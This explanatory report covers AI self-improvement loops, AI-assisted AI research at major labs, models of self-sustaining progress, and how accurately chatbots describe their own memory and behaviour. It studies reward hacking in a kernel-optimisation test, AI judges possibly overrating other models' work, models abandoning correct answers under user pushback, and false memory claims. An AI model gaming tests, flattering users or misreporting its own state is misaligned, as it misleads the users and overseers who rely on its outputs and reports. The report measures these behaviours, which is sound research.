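| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| After step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| After step 85 | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Weco's production agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

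The final agent beat the starting agent on all four, and noise in the scores can't explain the gap on the first three. We would not expect this if the seven rewrites had won only by luck. The weather result comes from one task and three runs per agent, but both rewritten agents found nearly the same solution every time, while the other two found a comparable one at most once.

The comparison with the human-built production agent is closer than "matches or exceeds" may suggest. The two agents are practically level on FML-Bench and differ by about one standard error on MLE-Bench. The loop's clearest win is on ALE-Bench, but there the production agent did no better than the simple agent the loop started from, so it may be a weak example of human engineering for that kind of problem.

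The gains extended beyond the model used in the loop to GPT-5.4 on FML-Bench and Gemini 3.1 Pro on WeatherBench 2. In a separate test on ALE-Bench with $20 per run, the rewritten agent with Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858, compared with 1796 for the starting agent with the much stronger Claude Fable 5. But on MLE-Bench, the new harness made no clear difference to Fable 5's performance.

Only the main run went through these outside tests, so they show that one run produced a better agent, but not how often the loop would. No independent replication appears to have been published, which matters because Weco sells research agents and built both the loop and the human-engineered agent it was compared with. Chen, Zhu and Zheng independently examined the paper's evidence but did not rerun the system.

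### Less reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the intended task. Weco tested for it with programs that run calculations on graphics chips. The agents saw only how fast each program ran on its own, and Weco then put each one into the training code of a larger model. Weco counted a result as reward hacking if the program ran more than 2% faster on its own but then either crashed in training or kept less than half of that speed-up.

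The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% after step 47, which matched the production agent, and to 32% at the end. The loop hadn't directly selected for this fall, because the grade never measured the behaviour and the tasks were of a kind the loop had not used. One possible cause is an instruction the loop added to the prompts, telling the model that the final score depends on data it can't see and that it should prefer general solutions.

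The test had only 38 combinations of program and training code. The number of cases fell from 21 to 12, and the final agent had three fewer than the production agent. The definition can also include programs that lose their advantage in a larger system even though the agent did not exploit the test, and an agent that never made anything faster would have a rate of zero.

### The ignition test

Weco's production agent proposed every rewrite in the main run, so the results so far provide little evidence about whether a rewritten agent is also better at improving agents. Weco tested this with a form of swap test it calls the ignition test. It ran the outer loop with the agent from step 47 and, for comparison, with the production agent. Both started from the same research agent, the step-47 agent itself, and tried to improve it in three runs of 50 steps each.

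The average final grade was 0.780 with the step-47 agent in charge and 0.782 with the production agent. The step-47 agent reached its final level after about 20 steps and the production agent after about 40, which could mean that the step-47 agent improves other agents more efficiently. But results varied between runs, and three runs per agent are too few to tell a small advantage from luck. Weco calls the test inconclusive and sees no obvious loss of ability in the step-47 agent, though a moderate loss or gain could go undetected in so few runs.

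The final scores also came from the same tasks that guided selection, so each includes some luck. A firmer answer would need more runs and outside tests of the agent each run produces, which Weco considers too expensive. The two sides took 300 steps in total, and each step required running a research agent on every task.

Other comparisons from the same starting point have been more favourable. MetaRSI's updated improver beat the original by 2.3 points. Chen, Zhu and Zheng list a similar result for Sivia, which learns how to revise an agent's skills. Its learned updater did better than its initial one when both revised the same skill with the same budget. The later improver also did better in three more studies, but they did not state that the budgets were equal. Hyperagents reported a transfer experiment, but it transferred both the agent that does the tasks and the one that proposes changes,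 so either could explain the result.

### Edits that fail on new tasks

Many harness edits transfer less well than those of AIDE². Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite the Mendel Gödel Machine, which raised an agent's accuracy from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 tasks that guided its edits. The same harness gained 10.0 and 13.3 points on two other coding benchmarks, roughly a quarter to a third of the original improvement. A harness produced by the Huxley-Gödel Machine in that study lost 3.4 points on one of those benchmarks. In tests of another system, RRSI, the version that scored highest on the development tasks scored within a point of the unedited harness on tasks of a different kind.

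*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared harness editing with making more attempts. Each method had five rounds on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents complete through a command line. The table gives the average success rate for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. In the second column, a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts passes.

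| Method | Model picks the answer, or the last one counts | Any of five attempts passes |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Editing one harness for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |

A single attempt with the original harness succeeded 68.2% of the time, so editing the harness without test results as a guide slightly lowered the agents' success rate.

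Wang and colleagues then let the system edit the harness using 45 tasks, used 10 others to choose a version, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after. One model gained 1.2 points, one stayed level and one lost 1.4. With only 34 test tasks, a real effect of a few points could go unnoticed. The search was also short, with five rounds compared to AIDE²'s 99 proposals, and a longer one might have found something better.

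The quality of the original harness probably explains part of the difference between these studies. *TransHarness* divides the effect of an edit into failures that it fixes and successes that it breaks. If an agent already solves a share p of its tasks, and an edit fixes a share r of its failures and breaks a share b of its successes, then:

change in success rate = (1 − p)r − pb

An edit that fixes 20% of an agent's failures and breaks 6% of its successes would raise a 20% success rate by 14.8 points but lower an 80% success rate by 0.8 points. The Darwin Gödel Machine started at 20% on SWE-bench, so it had far more failures to fix than successes to break. According to *TransHarness*, an automatically improved simple harness still trails OpenCode, a mature coding agent, when both use the same model.

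*One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the content of such edits across several programming languages and models. Most of the gains came from preventing mistakes in carrying out tasks the model could otherwise do. When a model rarely made such mistakes, editing its harness gained almost nothing. Some edits worked across languages, and Yang and colleagues could combine them into one general harness. Others suited the tools of a particular language, so the loop had to search again for each language. The changes that shortened AIDE²'s prompts fit this account, since almost any long task benefits when the agent doesn't run out of space in its context window.

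Harness edits can be very useful even if they never transfer. Wang and colleagues also tested agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover, and let them revise their harness separately for each game. With the same limit on actions, Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 43.3 with a fixed harness to 77.5, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote themselves tools for comparing successive screens and marking routes. Keeping notes on the game accounted for part of the gain. For GPT-5.6 Terra, notes alone added 4.8 points, and the ability to write tools and skills added another 12.3.

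## Language models as developers of their successors

Agents such as AIDE² improve the code around a frozen model. Language models also help build the models that will replace them. They write training code, run experiments and prepare data, and the company then trains a new set of weights. In the update rule, the current model helps write U, the procedure that produces θ′. Any benefit arrives only after a training run that can take months.

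CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop in July 2025. The workshop's report, *When AI Builds AI*, defines AI R&D automation as any use of AI that accelerates work on making AI systems more capable. The definition covers both a tool that completes a line of code and an agent that designs an experiment. The experts at the workshop disagreed about how likely such automation is to speed up progress dramatically, and some considered it an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

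### Who does which part of the work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, divides the work into six phases: deciding what to pursue, designing it, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing the results, and communicating them. For example, a researcher might suspect that a model would learn mathematics better if it saw easy problems first. Someone then has to decide that the idea deserves computing time, specify a fair comparison, sort the problems, train two small models, check whether any difference in their results is real, and persuade colleagues to include the change in the next big training run.

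Agents now do much of the work in the middle of this list. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) sorts the text that the company's coding agents produce by Epoch's phases. Every kind of work grew between January and August, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. People still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

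Similarly, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when it has to choose the goal. One employee said that people have the ideas, and models implement and test them about ten times faster than before.

### AlphaEvolve and one per cent of a training run

An early measured case is AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, runs and scores each version automatically, and builds on the best ones. Google applied it to kernels, the low-level routines that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. For a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini, AlphaEvolve found a way to divide up the work that made the kernel 23% faster on average, which reduced Gemini's total training time by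 1%.

The two numbers differ because the kernel accounts for only part of the training time. Making the kernel 23% faster cuts its running time by about 19%. If that saves 1% of the total training time, the kernel originally took up roughly 5% of the total, so even eliminating its running time would have shortened training by only about 5%.

A 1% saving is worth having on a very expensive training run, and Google measured it in the process it wanted to speed up. A Gemini model had helped make the training of Gemini models cheaper, a small, real instance of the feedback Good described in 1965. But people chose the kernel to optimize and the score used to judge it, and a 1% saving doesn't noticeably improve the next model's ability to find further savings. More than a year later, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) wrote in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers,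 that the automation of AI research "has only just begun".

### Eight times the code

The most widely quoted figure is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic counts lines that went into production and that its software can attribute to Claude. The true share is probably higher, because the software misses some of Claude's lines and other automatic tools wrote some of the lines not attributed to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code.

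In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Because total output grew so much, Claude's 80% share of merged code is weak evidence of how much labour it saves. If an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and merges 800 now, with 80% of them from Claude, the engineer would still be writing 160 lines a day, more than before.

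Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. They may be valuable, but Anthropic would probably not have assigned someone to them for that long, so counting them as four years saved would exaggerate how much the company's research has sped up.

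Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March 2026 it also asked 130 employees in its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because earlier METR research found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

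METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report to support its conclusions about automated research. METR objected to the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and their framing, and found that the answers provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

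Anthropic's estimate for research as a whole is much lower than eight or four. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic's August risk report described its AI research as significantly faster with AI assistance, but not yet twice as fast.

### Why faster coding doesn't speed up everything

A rule from computing known as Amdahl's law explains how an eightfold increase in code can fit with a less than twofold increase in the speed of research. If a fraction f of a job becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of:

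1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If writing code takes 40% of the time needed to get an idea into a model, and AI makes that part eight times faster, the whole project goes 1.54 times as fast. Even if code appeared instantly, the project would go only 1.67 times as fast, because the other 60% of the time would remain. The calculation assumes that the steps happen one after another and that nobody changes how they divide the work.

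As Anthropic's engineers produced more code, human review became a bottleneck. Claude now reviews every proposed change before it can merge, which relieves some of the pressure on human reviewers. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on old changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Employees also come up with more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

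Line counts also do not measure the quality of code, and a large volume of code that engineers find hard to understand could slow later work. Anthropic reports that many of its staff, though not all, thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

OpenAI's activity figures are similarly hard to interpret. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026 as use of its coding agent, Codex, grew. But OpenAI's computing capacity had also grown considerably since 2025, which lets people run more experiments even without better agents.

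### Work that Claude "leads"

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index that covers research work in general, not just coding. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. An AL5 system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, test a solution and deploy it without human involvement.

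Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of it was at AL5. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls this the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. However, the index behind these figures measures who does the work, and an organisation can hand over a quarter of its tasks to AI without finishing its projects much sooner.

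A modest improvement in ability can also cause a sharp rise in the index. Suppose many tasks count as AL3 because each needs one human correction partway through. If a slightly better model no longer needs that correction, all of them can move to AL4 at about the same time. The share of work that Claude leads then rises sharply, even though the research group may save only a few minutes on each task.

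Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, based on Slack messages and other internal records. A Claude model might overrate another Claude model's contribution, for the same reasons that a judge inside a self-improvement loop can favour the system it trains. The records may also have changed as agents wrote more of them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. Having people rate a random sample of tasks from both months, without knowing the dates, would show how much of the rise depends on the rater.

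### From 3 to 52 times faster on a fixed test

Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

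This is good evidence that Claude improved at optimising code toward a fixed goal, since the task and the checks stayed the same. It doesn't mean that Anthropic trains its models 52 times faster. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how much the starting code can be improved. Production code has less room for improvement because experts have already worked on it. AlphaEvolve's 23% gain on a kernel that engineers had already tuned is a better guide to how much such skill can improve production code.

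Anthropic has also tested Claude on an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The test measures how much of the gap a method closes between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing.

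The agents proposed and ran every experiment, so they did more than follow a plan. But they had perhaps ten times as many working hours as the two researchers. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A clear score also lets agents try many ideas and discard the failures with little effort, but much AI research has no such score until a large training run is over.

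### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tried to measure research judgement more directly. It collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each proposal with what the researcher had done. This judge preferred the proposals of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

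Anthropic picked moments when the human choice had gone badly, so the 64% figure doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. On another 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A model running a whole project would face both kinds of moment and wouldn't know which kind it was in.

The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because the models were tested on the same moments. But with 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of about 8 points, and the judge was again a Claude model. Anthropic calls the result an early signal.

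### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and on 6 September it announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the goal. OpenAI defines the intern as a human-directed system that can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days. Its next goal is an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), that system would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

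OpenAI reports that by mid-August its median researcher used more than $600 of model output a day at its public prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. It also reports that agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. A researcher who keeps four agents running for six hours a day produces three agent-workdays, whether or not the agents accomplish anything. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* says the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they can replace.

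OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It grouped tasks by how long they would take a person and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose from January to July in several groups, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention.

That is consistent with the claim about the intern, because OpenAI's definition includes human direction, but the claim leaves open how much the agents depend on that direction. An intervention could be a brief reply to a question or the idea that saved a failing task. The percentage also covers only successes, so it doesn't show how often agents failed even with help.

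Agents have visibly affected troubleshooting at OpenAI. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical support channel also declined. This evidence is useful because it concerns a real bottleneck and doesn't rely on a model grading its own work, although OpenAI's account is partly anecdotal.

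### Tests by outsiders

Outside researchers have tested agents on work that is harder to score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), a team that included researchers from Princeton and the UK AI Security Institute gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The researchers who wrote those two papers then graded the results.

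The agents did all the engineering without human help but could not make substantial progress on either question, and the authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Since the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have found the answers online or learned them in training. The graders also knew the subject far better than an ordinary reviewer.

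Two papers are a small sample, and an author may undervalue an approach that differs from their own. But the failure occurred in the part of research where the companies' data also show the most human involvement. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that an agent in the same project had earlier been asked to build and release an iPhone app. The app reached the App Store for about $1,000, including $25 for development. Building an app has a recognisable end point, whereas an open research question requires the agent to work out what would count as an answer.

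Even small models now do well on machine-learning engineering, where a program can score the result. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), from the company Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University, describes an open model with 35 billion weights that trained on the results of machine-learning programs it had written and run. Its developers tested it on MLE-Bench Lite, a subset of the competitions in MLE-Bench, with 12 hours and one consumer graphics card per task. An attempt earns a medal if it would have ranked high enough among the human competitors.

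Before this training, the underlying model won medals in 39.4% of attempts. After it, the model won them in 60.6% with the same harness and 71.2% with an improved one. The last figure is higher than GPT-5.5's with OpenAI's Codex and close to GPT-5.6 Sol's. These percentages correspond to 26, 40 and 47 medals in 66 attempts, which is enough attempts to make the gain from training convincing but too few to make much of small gaps between leading systems.

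The first comparison is close to a swap test, because the two models had the same harness, tasks and budget. The trained model is better at improving machine-learning programs, but its developers have not shown that it is better at training its own successor. To show that, they would need another round in which the old and new models each train a copy of the same model.

Debugging is still difficult for language models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises results that Anthropic and OpenAI have published about their recent models. The models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they rarely solved complex debugging problems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that OpenAI's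 experienced researchers can complete.

### When progress would sustain itself

Researchers could measure precisely how much AI speeds up research and still not know whether the gains will build on one another. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that speeds up even when the number of human researchers, the supply of computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. AI companies currently add more of all these inputs every year, so faster progress alone doesn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining.

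Their model starts with algorithmic efficiency, A, which measures how little computing a company needs to train an AI model of a given ability. If a new method halves the computing required, A doubles. Researchers raise A, which makes AI models more capable, and more capable models add to the research effort that raises A further.

The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. The model needs four of them:

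- a: how much the discovery of new improvements rises with A itself. It is below 1 if further improvements get harder to find.
- b: how much discovery rises with research effort.
- c: how much research effort rises with the capability of AI models.
- d: how much the capability of AI models rises with A.

A 1% increase in A raises the rate of discovery directly by a per cent. It also raises capability by d per cent, which raises research effort by c times that and discovery by b times that. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the total is more than 1%:

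a + bcd > 1

The threshold is 1 because A grows at a constant percentage rate when a 1% increase in A also raises the yearly addition to A by 1%. If the addition rises by 2% instead, the percentage rate increases, and if it rises by less than 1%, the rate falls.

As long as a is below 1, subtracting it from both sides and dividing by 1 − a gives:

(b / (1 − a)) × c × d > 1

The first factor, the return to research, equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort over a period of steady progress, so Cunningham and colleagues can estimate it without knowing a and b separately. In agriculture, semiconductors and other industries, a is well below 1, and steady progress has required more and more researchers.

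Under the formula, progress could slow down even if AI took over every research task. This would happen if the difficulty of finding improvements grew faster than new models increased the research effort. So Good could have been wrong to consider an intelligence explosion certain once machines could design better machines.

### Putting the numbers in

Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and assume that research effort does too, which makes the return to research 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that d is about 6.5 on this scale, so tripling a model's effective computing adds about 7 points to its score.

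With these values, the condition becomes c > 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional ECI point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

No study has measured c directly. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough comparison using the 16-point rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Opus 4.8. They assume that AI gave no clear benefit at the start, because a METR experiment in early 2025 found that AI slowed experienced developers down. For Opus 4.8, they use the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, which works out to about 9% per point. Meeting the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain.

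They conclude that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops appear to be getting stronger. The 9% figure is probably too high for the period, since they consider the fourfold estimate very likely an overestimate. If the true gain was twofold, the figure would be about 4.4% per point.

Changing the uncertain inputs shows what the verdict depends on:

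| Return to research | Gain in productivity over 16 points | Value of the formula (the threshold is 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, as Cunningham and colleagues assume | Fourfold | 0.56 |
| 1 | Twofold | 0.28 |
| 1.9 | Fourfold | 1.07 |
| 1.9 | Twofold | 0.54 |

The 1.9 is the highest of the central estimates that Chan and colleagues cite for three fields of AI research; the lowest is 1.2. The result crosses the threshold only when the highest return is combined with the staff's own estimate. The finding that the past year and a half as a whole fell below the threshold is therefore fairly robust.

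They are less reassuring about the present, because 9% is an average. If the entire fourfold gain had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, the gain per point there would be about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect c to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

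That growth could also move the estimate in the other direction. Computing for agents is an input to research, so if it is growing that quickly, total research effort may be more than tripling each year. The return to research would then be below 1 unless algorithmic progress had also sped up.

### Growth spurts

The loop could also cross the threshold for a while and then weaken. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half of the computing. If AI keeps making only the first more efficient, the total computing falls by half at most. Progress would be quick at first, then nearly stop until AI could also improve the second process. The kernel that AlphaEvolve improved is a small example, since making it faster could reduce the total by at most about 5%.

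AI is likely to help most where improvements are easy to test. Developers can check whether a new kernel is faster in seconds, but they may need an expensive training run to learn whether a new model design is better. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect progress in narrow abilities such as programming and mathematics to accelerate before progress in broader ones. A company could get better at optimising its own training code very quickly while its models improved at other work at about the usual pace.

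Some algorithmic improvements also help only in larger models. In the most extreme version that Cunningham and colleagues consider, better algorithms add nothing once they advance beyond what the available training compute can support. AI researchers could then produce better methods that the company can't use until it has more chips. Estimates that treat better algorithms and more compute as interchangeable, including the value of 6.5 for d, would overstate how much progress software alone can produce.

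### The case for expecting the threshold soon

Chan and colleagues agree that productivity gains have not reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose companies are trying to automate AI research.

They consider what would happen once AI did all of the research. They estimate that if expert-level systems need about as much computing power as today's, one leading company's present computing supply could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that companies now employ. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more of these systems, and the additional systems would find further improvements. Research effort could therefore keep growing without the company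 hiring more people.

In that situation, the return to research determines the outcome. If it is above 1, the growing workforce outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding improvements. Chan and colleagues calculate that with a return of 1.2 to 1.9 and no other bottlenecks, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. The 9% per point is compatible with these returns because it describes a period when people still did much of the work and AI added only part of the research effort.

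It is unclear whether full automation is close. Chan and colleagues point out that the best systems now complete research tasks that take experts hours to days, up from seconds in 2023. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI will be able to do months-long projects by mid-2028. But the tasks behind these trends mostly have clear measures of success, and the NeurIPS experiment suggests that ability on those tasks may not carry over to open questions.

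Anthropic responds that AI seldom advances through brilliant ideas. Major inventions come years apart, and in between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. Anthropic says Claude is good at that kind of work. Even if Claude never learns to choose problems well, people could spend nearly all their time choosing them and leave the rest to Claude. Anthropic also thinks models may acquire research taste, just as they eventually learned to explain jokes.

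This is a reasonable argument for faster progress but a weaker one for self-sustaining acceleration. If people continue to choose the problems, the number of people and the speed at which they work will eventually limit the whole process, as Amdahl's law predicts. The rise from 51% to 64% in the next-step test is some evidence that models are acquiring judgement, but the 20% figure for moments when researchers had chosen well suggests that this judgement still needs to improve considerably.

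Computing power may be the more serious obstacle. Researchers need it to test their ideas, and a million automated researchers sharing the same chips could spend most of their time waiting. Chan and colleagues accept that, on the limited data available, software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. The obstacle is much smaller if results from small experiments hold at large scale, but nobody outside the AI companies has enough data to tell whether they do.

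In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and within a week the computing allocated to that class of model fell by 59%. Researchers moved other experiments onto the freed chips, which made up for about 85% of the decline. They evidently had plenty of experiments waiting for chips, and more ideas from AI would have to compete with those for the same machines.

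A large training run can also take three months or more, and the new model can't do research until it has been trained. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could keep improving one model through further training instead of starting again, but they don't know how far that would go. The need for more data is another constraint in fields such as biology, where testing an idea may require a slow laboratory experiment.

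Forecasts differ widely. In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computing, which combines more chips with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median for superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, was 8%. In May 2026, Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's account, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. The survey is old for this subject, and Clark's forecast is about what a system could do. Such a system might not accelerate progress as much as the survey question required.

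Companies could narrow the disagreement by publishing how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running agents. Cunningham and colleagues have found no public data on how much companies spend running agents. They also propose a randomised trial to measure how much extra capability adds to productivity. A company could give some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, with the same computing budget, and compare how much each group's work improves the next model. Dividing the difference by the gap in ECI points between the two models would give a direct estimate of the productivity gain per point, which now comes from a staff survey.

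## Testing a claim that a chatbot remembers or has learned

A company can test whether a new model speeds up its research by giving the model to some teams and not to others. Someone who uses a chatbot at home rarely has such a comparison. They may feel that the chatbot knows them better than it did last month, and its replies may seem to confirm this, with statements such as "I will remember this" or "I have been learning from our talks".

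### What a chatbot can report about its memory

A model generates claims about its memory or learning the same way it generates any other text. "I will remember this" is a likely reply to someone who shares something personal, and the model can write it whether or not the harness saves anything. *PatchLens* (2026), a project that explains the inner workings of models to non-experts, makes a related point in a quiz answer, which says that a model's account of its own answer is more generated text and does not come from a record of its internal steps.

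The claim "I have been learning from our talks" is even harder for a model to check. Its weights carry no dates, and it has no access to a training log or to last month's version for comparison. It can describe its memory correctly if its context contains the relevant information, such as saved notes or a description of the memory feature, but that text can also lead it to make false claims. *AUGUSTUS* (2025) reproduces a prompt that tells a model its ability to edit its long-term memory is "a key part of what makes you a sentient person". If the model then claims to be a person, a user who can't see the prompt might think it discovered this about itself.

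In the audit by Jarin and colleagues, an assistant's acknowledgement that it had saved a fact was a poor guide to whether the fact stayed in its memory, even allowing for a rough comparison. In the accounts with pasted text, Gemini acknowledged saving the facts in 82.3% of cases on average, but the auditors later found only 44.6% of the facts in its memory. ChatGPT acknowledged saving them in 74.4% of cases, and the auditors found 84.3% stored. The auditors calculated the two percentages differently, and they deleted the chats before checking, so some facts may have existed only in those chats.

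A chatbot's denial that it remembers something is no more reliable than its claim that it does. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes people who referred to earlier sessions as if the model could read them. When one asked "do you remember our last convo?", the model replied that it could not. That answer is correct for a chatbot without a memory store, but Copilot also denied having a birth date that it later disclosed. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) suggests asking where the information is stored, how long it stays there and how the product reuses it, instead of asking whether the model remembers.

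### How accurately models describe themselves

Models get other things wrong about themselves besides memory. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared 12 models' predictions of their own behaviour with what they did on nine sets of tests. One set measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each exam subject when the user pushed back. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly predicted that it would never do this in any subject.

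Across all the tests, the correlation between predicted and actual rates averaged 0.04, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive one. Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But it was 0.28 when the researchers asked the same models about "capable AI agents in general", so the models seemed to be drawing on general knowledge of AI assistants. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro predicted their own behaviour no better than the smaller models did. Models also predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general.

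Language models also tend to overrate their abilities. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chance of completing command-line tasks before starting them. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set of tasks, the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points.

Under some conditions, models describe their training accurately. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, fine-tuned models on decisions that reflected particular preferences, but didn't train them to describe those preferences. After enough training, some models could report them accurately. The preferences had moved to earlier layers of the network, which may have made them available to the parts that put information into words. Blandfort and Pawar improved models' predictions of their own behaviour by fine-tuning them on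 records of it. However, the fine-tuning also changed that behaviour, so the models partly described how they had behaved before it.

Researchers disagree about how far such abilities extend. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers added a pattern representing a concept to a model's internal activity and asked whether the model noticed anything. Claude models reported the change correctly only some of the time. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a control in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often mistook this for tampering with their internal activity, even when instructed to distinguish the two. They may have detected something unusual without identifying its source. Singh and colleagues could not run this control on the Claude models used in the first study.

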